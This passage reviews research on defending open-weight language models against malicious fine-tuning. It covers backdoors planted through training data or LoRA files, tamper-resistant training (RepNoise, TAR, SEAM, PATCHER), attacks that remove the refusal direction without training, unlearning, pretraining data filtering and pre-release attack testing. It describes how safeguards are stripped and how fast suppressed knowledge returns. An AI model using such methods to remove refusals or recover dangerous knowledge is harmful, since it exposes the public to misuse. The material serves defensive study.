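A provider can also repair a model after fine-tuning. The most direct method is more safety training. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* found that most training methods had limited success at this, and that repair could make a model less useful. In one case, a Llama 3.1 model's average usefulness score fell from 77.5 to 55.8.

Other methods edit the weights without retraining. Safe LoRA compares a base model with its safety-trained version to estimate which directions in the weights represent safety. It then adjusts the layers of the LoRA update that differ most from those directions. Antidote uses harmful examples to find and remove the weights that contribute most to harmful output.

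Li and colleagues tested both against a backdoor planted through the fine-tuning data. This was one of several tests that paired a defence from one phase (before, during or after fine-tuning) with an attack from another phase. The table shows the share of 50 harmful requests that each model answered when the trigger was present, before and after repair.

| Model | Antidote | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|
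| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 84% → 44% | 80% → 70% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4% → 6% | 8% → 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 64% → 98% | 74% → 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 70% → 70% | 62% → 36% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 94% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

Antidote helped one model but made the three-billion-parameter base model much worse. Without the trigger, that model had answered 4% of harmful requests before the repair and answered 88% after it. Safe LoRA did less damage but usually left most of the backdoor in place. Small differences mean little here, because Safe LoRA's apparent cure of Qwen3-4B-Instruct involved only four requests. The attack's success rate also varied between tests, and had been 56% on that model in another of the survey's tests. In that test, a little extra refusal training cut the rate to 6%, but on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct the rate was 82% before the same training and 88% after.

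Defences did even worse against attacks on other parts of the model. Without Safe LoRA, a backdoor hidden in a shared LoRA file succeeded between 90% and 96% of the time, and Safe LoRA lowered that by at most about four percentage points. Three defences that providers apply before fine-tuning had almost no effect on a backdoor in the model's embeddings, which still worked at least 98% of the time in all nine combinations of model and defence. One of the three, Vaccine, is weak even against the attack it was made for. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison across four tasks, its average harmful score was 40.9%, worse than the 33.6% without a defence.

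Li and colleagues conclude that a defence built for one phase rarely works against attacks from another, and they recommend combining several. Antibody offers some support for this, because its changes before and during fine-tuning worked better together than those made before fine-tuning did alone. But some of the failures the survey reports don't apply to a fine-tuning service. The embedding backdoor makes a model misclassify text and doesn't target refusals. Planting it or merging a malicious LoRA file requires direct access to the weights, which a customer who can only upload examples doesn't have. The backdoor planted through training data is more relevant to a provider, but the survey tested repairs for it only on models with one to four billion parameters.

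## Making released weights resist tampering

A developer who releases a model's weights gives up the controls that a fine-tuning service keeps. The developer can defend the weights only before release. After that, the attacker chooses every update and when to stop. Released weights are tamper-resistant if harmful changes to them fail, require a lot of resources or damage the model.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, sorted fifteen defences by which of two conditions for a useful attack they try to block. The attack must leave the model both harmful and capable, because a model that agrees to everything but writes nonsense is useless. Anchoring defences try to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour. Self-destruction defences let the model learn it but make the training ruin the model's general ability.

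An attacker wants two losses to be low. The harmful loss L_h is the model's average prediction loss on answers that fulfil harmful requests, and the capability loss L_c is the same average on ordinary tasks. Anchoring is meant to keep L_h high throughout the attack, while self-destruction is meant to make L_c rise as L_h falls.

### Four loss templates

All fifteen defences include an ordinary safety-training loss,

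L_align(θ) = L_s(θ) + L_c(θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights and L_s is the loss on refusals of harmful requests. They differ in how they represent the future attacker, and Zloczower and colleagues reduce these differences to four templates.

**A robust basin.** The defender trains on the worst case within a limited neighbourhood:

max_(δ∈Δ) L_align(θ + δ) + λ · L_c(θ)

Here δ is a change to the weights or activations, Δ is the set of changes the defender considers, and λ scales the last term. The objective extends latent adversarial training to changes in the weights. If the loss stays low everywhere near the released weights, a short attack should not move them far enough to remove refusals. Vaccine, which did poorly in the tests of fine-tuning services, is of this type, as is VAA, which also gives more weight to the group of safety examples that the model currently handles worse.

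**Removal of harmful information.** The defender tries to empty the model's activations of anything an attacker could use:

L_align(θ) − β · L_h(θ) + α · R_purge(θ; D_h)

D_h is a set of harmful examples, and R_purge is a penalty on useful structure in the activations they produce. Because of the minus sign, training pushes up the loss on harmful examples, and α and β set the strength of the two terms.

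**A simulated attack.** The defender attacks a copy of the model and trains on the outcome:

L_align(θ) + λ · R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D_h)

θ′ is the set of weights after the simulated attack, and R is a penalty on whatever the defender doesn't want to find there. If R is low when the attacked model still refuses, this is anchoring, and the first stage of Antibody works this way. If R is low when the attacked model is broken, it is self-destruction. A method called CTRAP simulates one harmful step and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token.

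**A coupling.** The defender ties progress on harmful data to damage elsewhere, without simulating an attack:

L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ; D_h, D_c)

D_c is a set of harmless tasks, and L_couple is low when learning from D_h would make the model worse at them. One method, SDD, aims for the same effect through its choice of training examples. It trains the model to respond to harmful requests with fluent answers about something else, in the hope that undoing this behaviour will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

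Each template requires the defender to assume a limited attacker. Δ has a fixed size, R_purge deals with the activations the model has before release, the simulated attack has a fixed length, and the coupling holds for the weights the defender trained. An attacker who has the weights is not bound by these limits, so Zloczower and colleagues predicted that protection would wear off as an attack continued. This argument is plausible but not a proof, since a basin could in principle be too wide for any practical attack to leave.

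### RepNoise, TAR and SEAM

RepNoise, which Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, introduced, is the standard example of removing information. Its loss is

ℓ_stability + α · ℓ_noise − β · ℓ_ascent

where ℓ_stability is the loss on harmless text and ℓ_ascent is the loss on harmful answers. The new term is

ℓ_noise = KL(p(Z | X) ‖ N(0, I))

Z stands for the activations that a harmful text X produces, N(0, I) is normally distributed noise, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In practice the researchers replaced KL with a measure that is easier to estimate, applied layer by layer. A model computes its output from its activations, so the output can't contain more information about the input than the activations do. If every harmful text produces the same kind of noise, the later layers have no information to build a harmful answer from. Raising the harmful loss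 alone doesn't achieve this, because the earlier layers can still carry the information.

In an early test, Rosati and colleagues ran six fine-tuning attacks of different strengths on Llama-2-7B-chat and scored its harmfulness from 0 to 1. The attacks raised the undefended model's score from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, but with RepNoise the score ended between 0.08 and 0.13. Extra refusal training gave no protection (0.74 to 0.76), and a version of RepNoise without the noise term failed against the stronger attacks.

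TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), simulates attacks. Its main version is meant to keep a model from relearning dangerous knowledge about subjects such as biological weapons, and a second version protects refusals. In the main version, a first stage pushes the activations on dangerous text towards random vectors, much as RepNoise does. The second stage then minimises

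α · E_(attack∼A)[L_TR(attack(θ))] + β · L_retain(θ)

A is a set of simulated fine-tuning attacks, E is the average over them, attack(θ) is the weights an attack produces, and L_retain is the loss on text the model should still handle well. L_TR is low if the attacked model remains safe. For dangerous knowledge, that means the model still spreads its probability over many next tokens instead of concentrating it on an answer. For refusals, it means the model is still more likely to refuse than to give a harmful reply.

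The exact gradient of L_TR would have to follow the influence of θ through every step of the simulated attack, which is very expensive. TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights:

attack(θ) = θ + shift, so that ∇_θ L_TR ≈ ∇_θ′ L_TR, with θ′ = attack(θ)

The defender computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original weights, θ. This keeps the computation manageable but does not account for how changing θ would change the weights the attack produces.

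SEAM is a coupling. Kuo and colleagues give its central term as the cosine similarity between two gradients,

L_SD = cos(g_h, g_c)

where g_h is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_c is the gradient of the loss on harmless ones. Training pushes this towards −1, so that the gradients point in opposite directions. As with training examples whose gradients oppose refusal, a small step that lowers the harmful loss then raises the loss on harmless text, so the attacker's progress makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM also trains refusals and directly raises the harmful loss, so it has an element of anchoring.

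### Repeating the original tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran the published tests of RepNoise and TAR on the models that the defences' developers had released. They used only the kinds of attack that the developers had claimed the defences could withstand, yet very small changes were enough to reverse the original conclusions.

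Qi and colleagues tested RepNoise with the original code, data and settings, and only shuffled the training examples, which the original code had kept in a fixed order. They did five runs at each of two learning rates, and in the worst run the defended model became almost as harmful as an attacked model with no defence. The published numbers fell within the range of the new ones, so the original result was real but lucky. They also found that 75.3% of the test questions had appeared in the data used to train and attack the model. Using a standard training program instead of the original custom one made the attack succeed more consistently.

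TAR had the same weakness. The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice biology questions, on which guessing scores 25% and the model had scored about 71% before TAR. The original paper reported that two attacks failed completely and a third reached about 45%. When the researchers ran each attack five times, the best run of each scored above 60%. Much of the apparent protection came from very large gradients in the first few steps of an attack, which damaged the model before it could learn anything. Attacks that avoided this early instability reliably recovered most of the knowledge.

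Averaging the results over 28 attacks also made TAR look stronger in the original paper, because most of the attacks were variations on one method. Two used LoRA, which the paper found largely defeated the defence, but they had little effect on the average.

Neither RepNoise nor TAR removed what it was supposed to remove. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 examples with no harmful requests brought back much of its harmful behaviour. Training the TAR model on harmless text restored most of its score on questions about dangerous biology. Harmless text can't teach a model how to make a weapon, so the knowledge must still have been in the model. An earlier release of the TAR model could answer some of these questions even without further training. It scored near chance when they were in the standard format but above 45% when they were in the model's normal chat format.

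A later release of TAR fixed that problem, but a developer could hardly release the resulting model as a general assistant, however well it resisted tampering. The model often answered harmless biology questions with gibberish. Its accuracy fell from 74.4% to 4.8% in school mathematics and from 54.7% to 21.1% on a programming test. Its compliance with ordinary harmful requests also rose, from 4.3% to 18.8% on one test, probably because the new training had overwritten some of its refusals.

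### Training for longer

These failures could reflect two immature methods and careless testing. Zloczower and colleagues tested whether a defence that works at first keeps working if the attacker keeps training the model. They applied six defences (Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and an adapted unlearning method) to four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They then put each defended model through the same harmful training at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. They measured harmfulness and capability at 21 points in each run, and attacked the undefended models in the same way for comparison.

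All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale, which runs from 0 to 1. That count alone is weak evidence, because it includes rises as small as 0.022. The comparison with undefended models is stronger evidence against the defences. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one ended at 0.528.

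Elsewhere the outcome depended a good deal on the defence and the model. These are four of the runs at the highest learning rate, with capability measured as average accuracy on 600 questions:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2-7B | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr-7B | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3-8B | Peak of 0.363, then 0.241 at the end | 0.455 → 0.255 |
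| VAA on Zephyr-7B | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

Vaccine failed completely in this run, since the attacker got a model that was both harmful and more capable than the one released. CTRAP is meant to destroy the model's capability under attack, but capability fell by only about seven points. VAA did much better at denying the attacker a useful model, since the attacked Qwen3 model scored not far above guessing on tests that mostly offer four options. Self-destruction defences aim for this outcome, although Zloczower and colleagues class VAA as an anchoring defence.

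VAA on Zephyr is the only clear case of a defence withstanding attack, and it did so at all three learning rates. But the defended model started with a capability of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr, so the developer had already suffered much of the capability loss that the defence was meant to impose on the attacker. A longer attack than those tested might still have succeeded.

Each run used a single random seed and the same harmful dataset. The six defences did not include RepNoise, TAR or SEAM, and none of the six works mainly by removing harmful information. The study therefore supports the prediction for three of the four templates. The evidence for the remaining template, removing harmful information, is Qi and colleagues' work on RepNoise.

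### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

All of these defences assume that the attacker will train the model. Kuo and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who only wants answers the model could already give may not have to. They tested TAR and SEAM against removal of the refusal direction, which edits the weights without any training, and against a forced opening to the reply. Across several model sizes, these methods raised attack success from below 10% in nearly every case to between 16% and 96%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing the direction had these effects:

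| Test set | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection, which makes sense because its coupling only affects attacks that follow the harmful gradient, and this one doesn't. These figures are again for the best of up to 96 versions of the edit, but a search about a tenth as large, with the edit chosen on separate test requests, still achieved 85% of the full effect on average.

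TAR looks considerably stronger, but the comparison is questionable. The TAR model already complied with 29% of the HarmBench requests before any attack. The paper also reports both 33% and 77% for the full search on that test set, without explaining the difference. TAR had also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 68.0% to 47.4%, compared with 63.0% for SEAM, so some of its apparent resistance may just be a lack of competence.

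The remedy that Kuo and colleagues propose, abliteration-resistant tuning or ART, is another simulated attack. ("Abliteration" is a common name for removing the refusal direction.) At each training step, the defender finds the removal that would help an attacker most, applies it to get altered weights θ̃, and trains on

−log(L_h(θ̃) + ε)

together with the usual loss on refusals. The constant ε is a small number that keeps the logarithm finite. Minimising this makes harmful answers unlikely even after the direction is gone. Kuo and colleagues tested ART alone and in combination with TAR on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using BeaverTails requests:

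| Protection | Success of fine-tuning attack | Success of removing the direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART did nothing against fine-tuning, and TAR did relatively little against removal. Combining them gave some protection against both attacks, but each still succeeded on a large share of requests. In this experiment removal worked on 83% of requests to the TAR model, compared with 26% in the first table for the same base model and test set. TAR's resistance evidently depends heavily on how the model is trained.

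ART also made one small Gemma model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none. When added to TAR, however, it reduced over-refusal. Like the other defences, ART trains the model against an attack its designers already knew about, and nobody has yet reported an attack designed to defeat it.

### Stronger simulated attacks

If simulated attacks fail because they are too short, a defender can make them longer. The difficulty is cost, since TAR computes a fresh attack for every update of the defended model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which appeared in June, presents a method called PATCHER that simulates a long attack once and reuses the result. The defender trains a copy of the model on harmful data for several hundred steps, records the total change in the weights, δ, and then trains the real model on

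α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

where L is the loss on safe replies and α balances the attacked weights against the released ones. The same δ serves for up to 1,000 updates before the defender computes a new one. Training took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times if the two stages ran in parallel on separate graphics cards.

The paper's theory explains why length should help. Suppose the real attack will take T_test steps and the simulated one takes T_train, which is no larger. To first order in the learning rate η, the relative error in the gradient the defender trains on is at most

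η · (M₋ · T_test + M₊ · G · (T_test − T_train))

M₋ and M₊ limit how quickly the gradients of the harmful and safe losses can change, and G limits how large the harmful gradient can be compared with the safe one. A longer simulated attack shrinks the second term but leaves the first, which grows with the length of the real attack, T_test, even if the defender matches that length. The theory therefore supports longer simulations, but the attacker still has the advantage of choosing T_test last.

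In the main test, the attacker fine-tuned the model on mathematics problems mixed with one fifth harmful examples, and updated all the weights. The table compares PATCHER with ordinary safety training:

| Model | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.0% → 18.2% | 38.8% → 18.1% | 58.6% → 26.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.2% → 33.1% | 39.7% → 20.4% | 67.2% → 31.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 90.7% → 56.4% | 48.3% → 26.0% | 91.3% → 55.5% |

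These are substantial improvements, and the smaller model's accuracy in mathematics did not fall. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training on that model, though the researchers had shortened TAR's training to match the other methods' budgets. PATCHER also helped against jailbreaks, reducing the success rate of an optimised suffix from 53.5% of requests to 15.0%. This fits the earlier finding that prompt attacks and fine-tuning attacks exploit some of the same weaknesses.

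PATCHER's advantage stayed about the same when the attacker trained for longer on the same examples, which was not true of most of the defences that Zloczower and colleagues tested. It shrank when the attacker had more examples or used harmful data from another source. After training on one such dataset, the smallest model complied with 71.4% of the AdvBench requests with PATCHER and 76.1% without it.

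The researchers also tried to break their own defence. Changing one ordinary component of the attacker's training raised the attack's average success rate on the smallest model from about 21% to 44.9%, and another common choice raised it above 60%. Because the protected model resists small changes, it was also harder for honest users to fine-tune. When they used LoRA, accuracy in mathematics reached 16.6% to 20.0%, compared with 29.6% when they updated all the weights.

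### What a delay is worth

None of these defences is permanent. Qi and colleagues compare the problem to rating safes. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood 15 minutes of attack by an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools, and buyers find that rating useful even though every such safe can eventually be opened. A comparable defence could deter people with little skill or patience. It could also stop honest developers from accidentally removing a model's refusals, which Qi and colleagues count as progress.

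Delaying an attacker is less useful for a model than for a safe. Fifteen minutes matter with a safe because a guard may arrive, but nobody will interrupt an attacker who has a model on their own computer. One person who removes a model's protection can also post the result for everybody, whereas opening one safe doesn't open the others. The effort of a single attack is then divided among everyone who uses the altered model. A delay therefore protects best against people working alone and in the period before somebody shares an altered copy.

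In published tests, these defences have delayed attackers only briefly. Qi and colleagues estimate that their attacks on RepNoise took between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, and those on TAR up to 2.5 × 10¹⁸. On a graphics card that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second (an assumed but realistic speed), the attacks would take at most about four minutes for RepNoise and under two hours for TAR. Finding an attack that works takes more time and skill than running it, but others can reuse the attack once one person has found it.

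Rosati and colleagues proposed a direct measure of delay, the smallest number of training steps after which the model's harmfulness passes a chosen threshold. To be useful in practice, the measure should also require that the model is still capable at that point, since otherwise the attacker has gained nothing, and it should count the steps in failed runs. If a defence fails in one run in five, an attacker needs five runs on average, so a four-minute attack takes 20 minutes.

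The cost without a defence also matters. One could express the added cost as a ratio,

min_a C_a(θ_def) / min_a C_a(θ_0)

where θ_def and θ_0 are the weights with and without the defence. C_a is the expected cost of using attack a until the model is harmful enough and still capable enough, and the minimum picks the cheapest attack in each case. A ratio of 1 means the defence added nothing.

Zloczower and colleagues come closest to measuring the least training an attack needs, because they track harmfulness and capability together as training continues and include an undefended model for comparison. They describe most of the defences as delaying harm. But in most of the defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same range of training as in the undefended model, which suggests that the delay was often slight. Their curves can't give the exact minimum,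 because the early measurements come from runs planned to be much longer, and an attacker in a hurry would plan the run differently.

Steps are also a poor unit for comparing different kinds of attack. TAR is claimed to resist as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but removing the refusal direction takes no steps at all. Money, computing time and expert hours would be better units because they apply to every attack. Any measured figure is still only an upper limit on what an attack requires, because someone may later find an easier method. Like safe-makers, developers can honestly certify only that their product withstood certain tools, used by certain people, for a certain time. They should also report how much the protection reduced the model's abilities, because an attacker who finds one model too much trouble can download another.

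## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Tamper-resistant training tries to stop an attacker from changing how a model uses its knowledge. A developer could instead try to leave the model with no dangerous knowledge to use. A model that knows how to make a pathogen more dangerous but refuses to explain it is unwilling, while a model that never learned how is unable. An attacker's chance of getting a useful answer is roughly

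P(useful answer) = P(model complies) × P(answer is correct | model complies)

Jailbreaks and the removal of refusals make a model more likely to comply with a harmful request, but they don't add to its knowledge. A model that lacks the dangerous knowledge will comply but get the answer wrong. However, an attacker can still supply the missing facts through fine-tuning or in the prompt.

### Unlearning and relearning

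Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. One of the strongest methods, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), minimises roughly

‖h_new(x_f) − c · u‖² + α · ‖h_new(x_r) − h_orig(x_r)‖²

Here x_f is text on the subject to forget, x_r is other text, and h_orig and h_new are the model's activations before and during unlearning. The vector u is a random direction, c sets its length, and α balances the two terms. Training pushes the activations for x_f towards the random vector and keeps those for x_r close to their original values.

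Afterwards the model does badly on questions about the subject. That could mean the knowledge is gone, or that the model still has it but no longer uses it. Retraining on text that doesn't contain the missing facts can help show which is the case, as it did with TAR.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used circuit breakers to suppress models' knowledge related to biological weapons. Fine-tuning these models on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression. The same fine-tuning did not give this knowledge to models that had seen little about the subject in training, so the text can't have been its source. This is strong evidence that the circuit breakers had suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

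Retraining on the removed subject is harder to interpret, because the model may be learning the facts afresh, but the speed of recovery is still evidence of whether the knowledge was removed. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used RMU to remove biology knowledge from a small model trained on Wikipedia. The model regained its earlier performance in biology after 50 steps of retraining, while models trained without the biology articles needed 325 to 350 steps to reach that level. In a review, Casper and colleagues (2026) found that no method applied after pre-training had withstood more than several hundred steps of retraining when outsiders tested it.

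Distillation may remove knowledge that unlearning only suppressed. The developer trains a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the outputs of the unlearned model. Knowledge that remains in the old weights but no longer affects the outputs should not pass to the new model. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite 2025 work by Lee and colleagues in which a model distilled this way matched one trained only on harmless data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, those experiments used models of at most 500 million parameters and attacks of at most 500 steps. Distillation also requires training a second model, which will still learn any knowledge the first one reveals in its outputs.

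### Filtering the training data

A developer who has not yet trained the model can remove the material from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this for a set of biological topics that are related to weapons but safe enough to study openly. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. It keeps documents with fewer than two of the terms, which is over 90% of them.
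2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those that it judges to be about the subject.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little. In the main stage of training, they dropped every document the blocklist caught (8.4% of the total). They used the classifier only in one version of a shorter final stage.

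The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. A model can beat chance on the usual four-option test of dangerous knowledge by always picking the longest answer, which is right 46% of the time. On a version that hid the other options from the model, the models trained on filtered data scored at about chance. They saw no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

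The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pre-training. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack would cost about $50 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anybody able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get, and note that the documents and test questions they used, together with similar sets on other subjects, cost over $200,000 to produce. Getting the text is much easier if the relevant papers are public and the attacker only has to collect them.

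Filtering failed when the prompt contained the facts. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

Anthropic has run similar experiments. In August 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues there published work on using classifiers to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Rathi and Radford, the former also at Anthropic, describe the results as highly effective, but wanted a finer tool, because a harmless document may contain a few dangerous sentences. Their classifier labels individual tokens, and the training loss leaves out the labelled ones:

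L = −Σ_t (1 − m_t) · log p(x_t | x_<t)

where m_t is 1 if the classifier has marked token x_t and 0 otherwise. In a stricter version, a blank marker also replaces the labelled tokens, so the model never reads them.

The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology. With the stricter version, their largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the factor was about 30. Both factors grew with model size.

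In this experiment, the model trained with the stricter token filter learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as an unfiltered one, without refusing many others, even though a model may need to know something about a subject to recognise questions it should refuse. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can learn to separate familiar from unfamiliar material, which is enough for refusing a whole subject but not for finer distinctions within it.

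### Knowledge in removable weights

Filters make mistakes, and a model can learn from the documents they miss. Shilov and colleagues therefore let the model read the unwanted material but try to confine what it learns to a small set of weights, θ_forget, which they later delete. The rest of the weights are θ_retain. Training treats three kinds of text differently:

- On text labelled as unwanted, only θ_forget changes.
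- On text labelled as harmless, θ_forget is set to zero, so the model learns to manage without it.
- On text with no clear label, training proceeds normally.

Once θ_forget has begun to specialise, even unlabelled text on the unwanted subject mostly changes those weights. In one test, the researchers trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish. They treated Spanish as the unwanted knowledge and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted θ_forget, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about one million tokens. The method slowed the Wikipedia model's training on general knowledge by about 5% to 6%.

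The following figures compare each method with RMU by how much retraining text it took to restore the missing knowledge. They come from two studies with different subjects and model sizes.

| Method | Subject and model | Text needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | Biology, 254 million parameters | 6.5 to 7 times |
| Removable weights | Biology, 254 million parameters | 7 times |
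| Filtering documents | Medicine, 1.8 billion parameters | 1.5 times |
| Leaving tokens out of the loss | Medicine, 1.8 billion parameters | 3 times |
| Replacing tokens with a marker | Medicine, 1.8 billion parameters | 13 times |

In the medical experiment, filtering documents has a much smaller advantage than the results of *Deep Ignorance* suggest, and the factor of 7,000 shrinks to 13. The factor of 7,000 describes how little the model knew at the start, which is a poor guide to how long somebody would need to teach it.

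Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several subjects at once. They add a small module for each subject to every layer, so that the layer computes

h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σ_i m_i · E_i(h_in)

where E_core is the ordinary part of the layer, E_i is the module for subject i, and m_i is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. With different modules switched on, this one model behaved much like five models trained on differently filtered data, at a fifth of the training cost. In further tests with up to five billion parameters, the gap on removed subjects widened as models grew.

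A provider could switch the virology module on only for a vetted laboratory, and a developer releasing the weights could delete it. The resistance to retraining is less certain, because the attack in these tests used only about half a million tokens, roughly a 600th of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover some of the knowledge. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the approach to unwanted behaviour picked up during reinforcement learning, by adding removable parts to existing models of up to 32 billion parameters.

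### Measuring what an attacker could gain

A developer can estimate how much dangerous ability a model has, or could acquire, by attacking it before release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this at OpenAI for gpt-oss-120b. They assumed an attacker who had good engineers, specialist data and millions of dollars of computing time, but could not build such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to bring the refusal rate close to zero, which did not harm general ability. They then trained one version on biology with web access, and another on hacking challenges.

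The biology version improved substantially, mostly because it had stopped refusing and could use the web. It beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of the company's four biology tests, did worse than o3 on the other three, and remained below human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The hacking version barely improved. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, and it failed them because of problems such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which specialist training didn't fix.

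OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded neither version had reached its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The results contributed to the decision to release the model.

What a release adds for an attacker is the difference

max_a S(a(θ_new)) − max_(a, θ_old) S(a(θ_old))

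where S is a test score, a is an attack, θ_new is the model under review and θ_old is any model already available. Wallace and colleagues attacked gpt-oss but ran rival open models without equivalent fine-tuning, which makes the difference look too large. On the other hand, a better attack on gpt-oss might have raised its score. They did not try putting the filtered biology documents back through further pre-training, for example. They also warn that a series of releases, each adding little, could eventually become dangerous. There was not much room left on some tests even then. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that the best open and closed models were within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance on practical biological knowledge.

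The study also compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, which is discouraging for filtering. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the data on a subject leaves plenty to learn from, and the two models differed in other ways. But it does mean that a developer's statement that it filtered the data is weak evidence of safety without a test of what the model still knows.

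As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported attacking it like this before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, calls such testing necessary. Most of the later studies concern specialised biology models, whose developers often leave data on viruses out of training. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) considers attackers who fine-tune such a model on public data or extract information from its activations. James Black and colleagues fine-tuned one such model, Evo 2, on the viral genomes its developers had excluded, and some of its risky abilities improved, but they had no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with.

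Maiwald and colleagues ran the missing comparison on protein models, which predict the building blocks of proteins much as a language model predicts words. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse on viruses and had little effect on most other tasks. Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance, for less than $80 even with the largest model, which had three billion parameters. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a serious obstacle for much larger models. The tests measured scientific prediction, and nobody yet knows how to translate those scores into a risk of harm.

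### What withholding knowledge costs and what it misses

Legitimate users lose the same knowledge as attackers. In the medical experiment, models trained with token filtering were about ten times less likely to answer ordinary health questions correctly. Filters also remove harmless material. Shilov and colleagues cite a precision of 44% for the *Deep Ignorance* classifier when it catches 98% of the targeted documents, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. A hosted service can reduce the loss by giving trusted users a removable module or a database of documents. Honest users of an open-weight model would have to retrain it, and if that takes little compute, attackers can do it too.

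A model may also infer some of what the filter removed. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model only on experimental data about non-viral proteins. It made up 63% of its original shortfall in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and 33% on a second set of experiments. The unfiltered model gained more from the same data and stayed ahead, so general knowledge only partly substituted for the filtered data. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether language models can build dangerous abilities from harmless text in practice.

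Filtering is least promising for harms that require no specialist knowledge, such as writing abuse or posing as a lonely stranger on a dating app. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to comply. Hacking is an intermediate case. It requires technical knowledge, but defenders need most of the same knowledge, and much of the remaining skill is ordinary programming and persistence.

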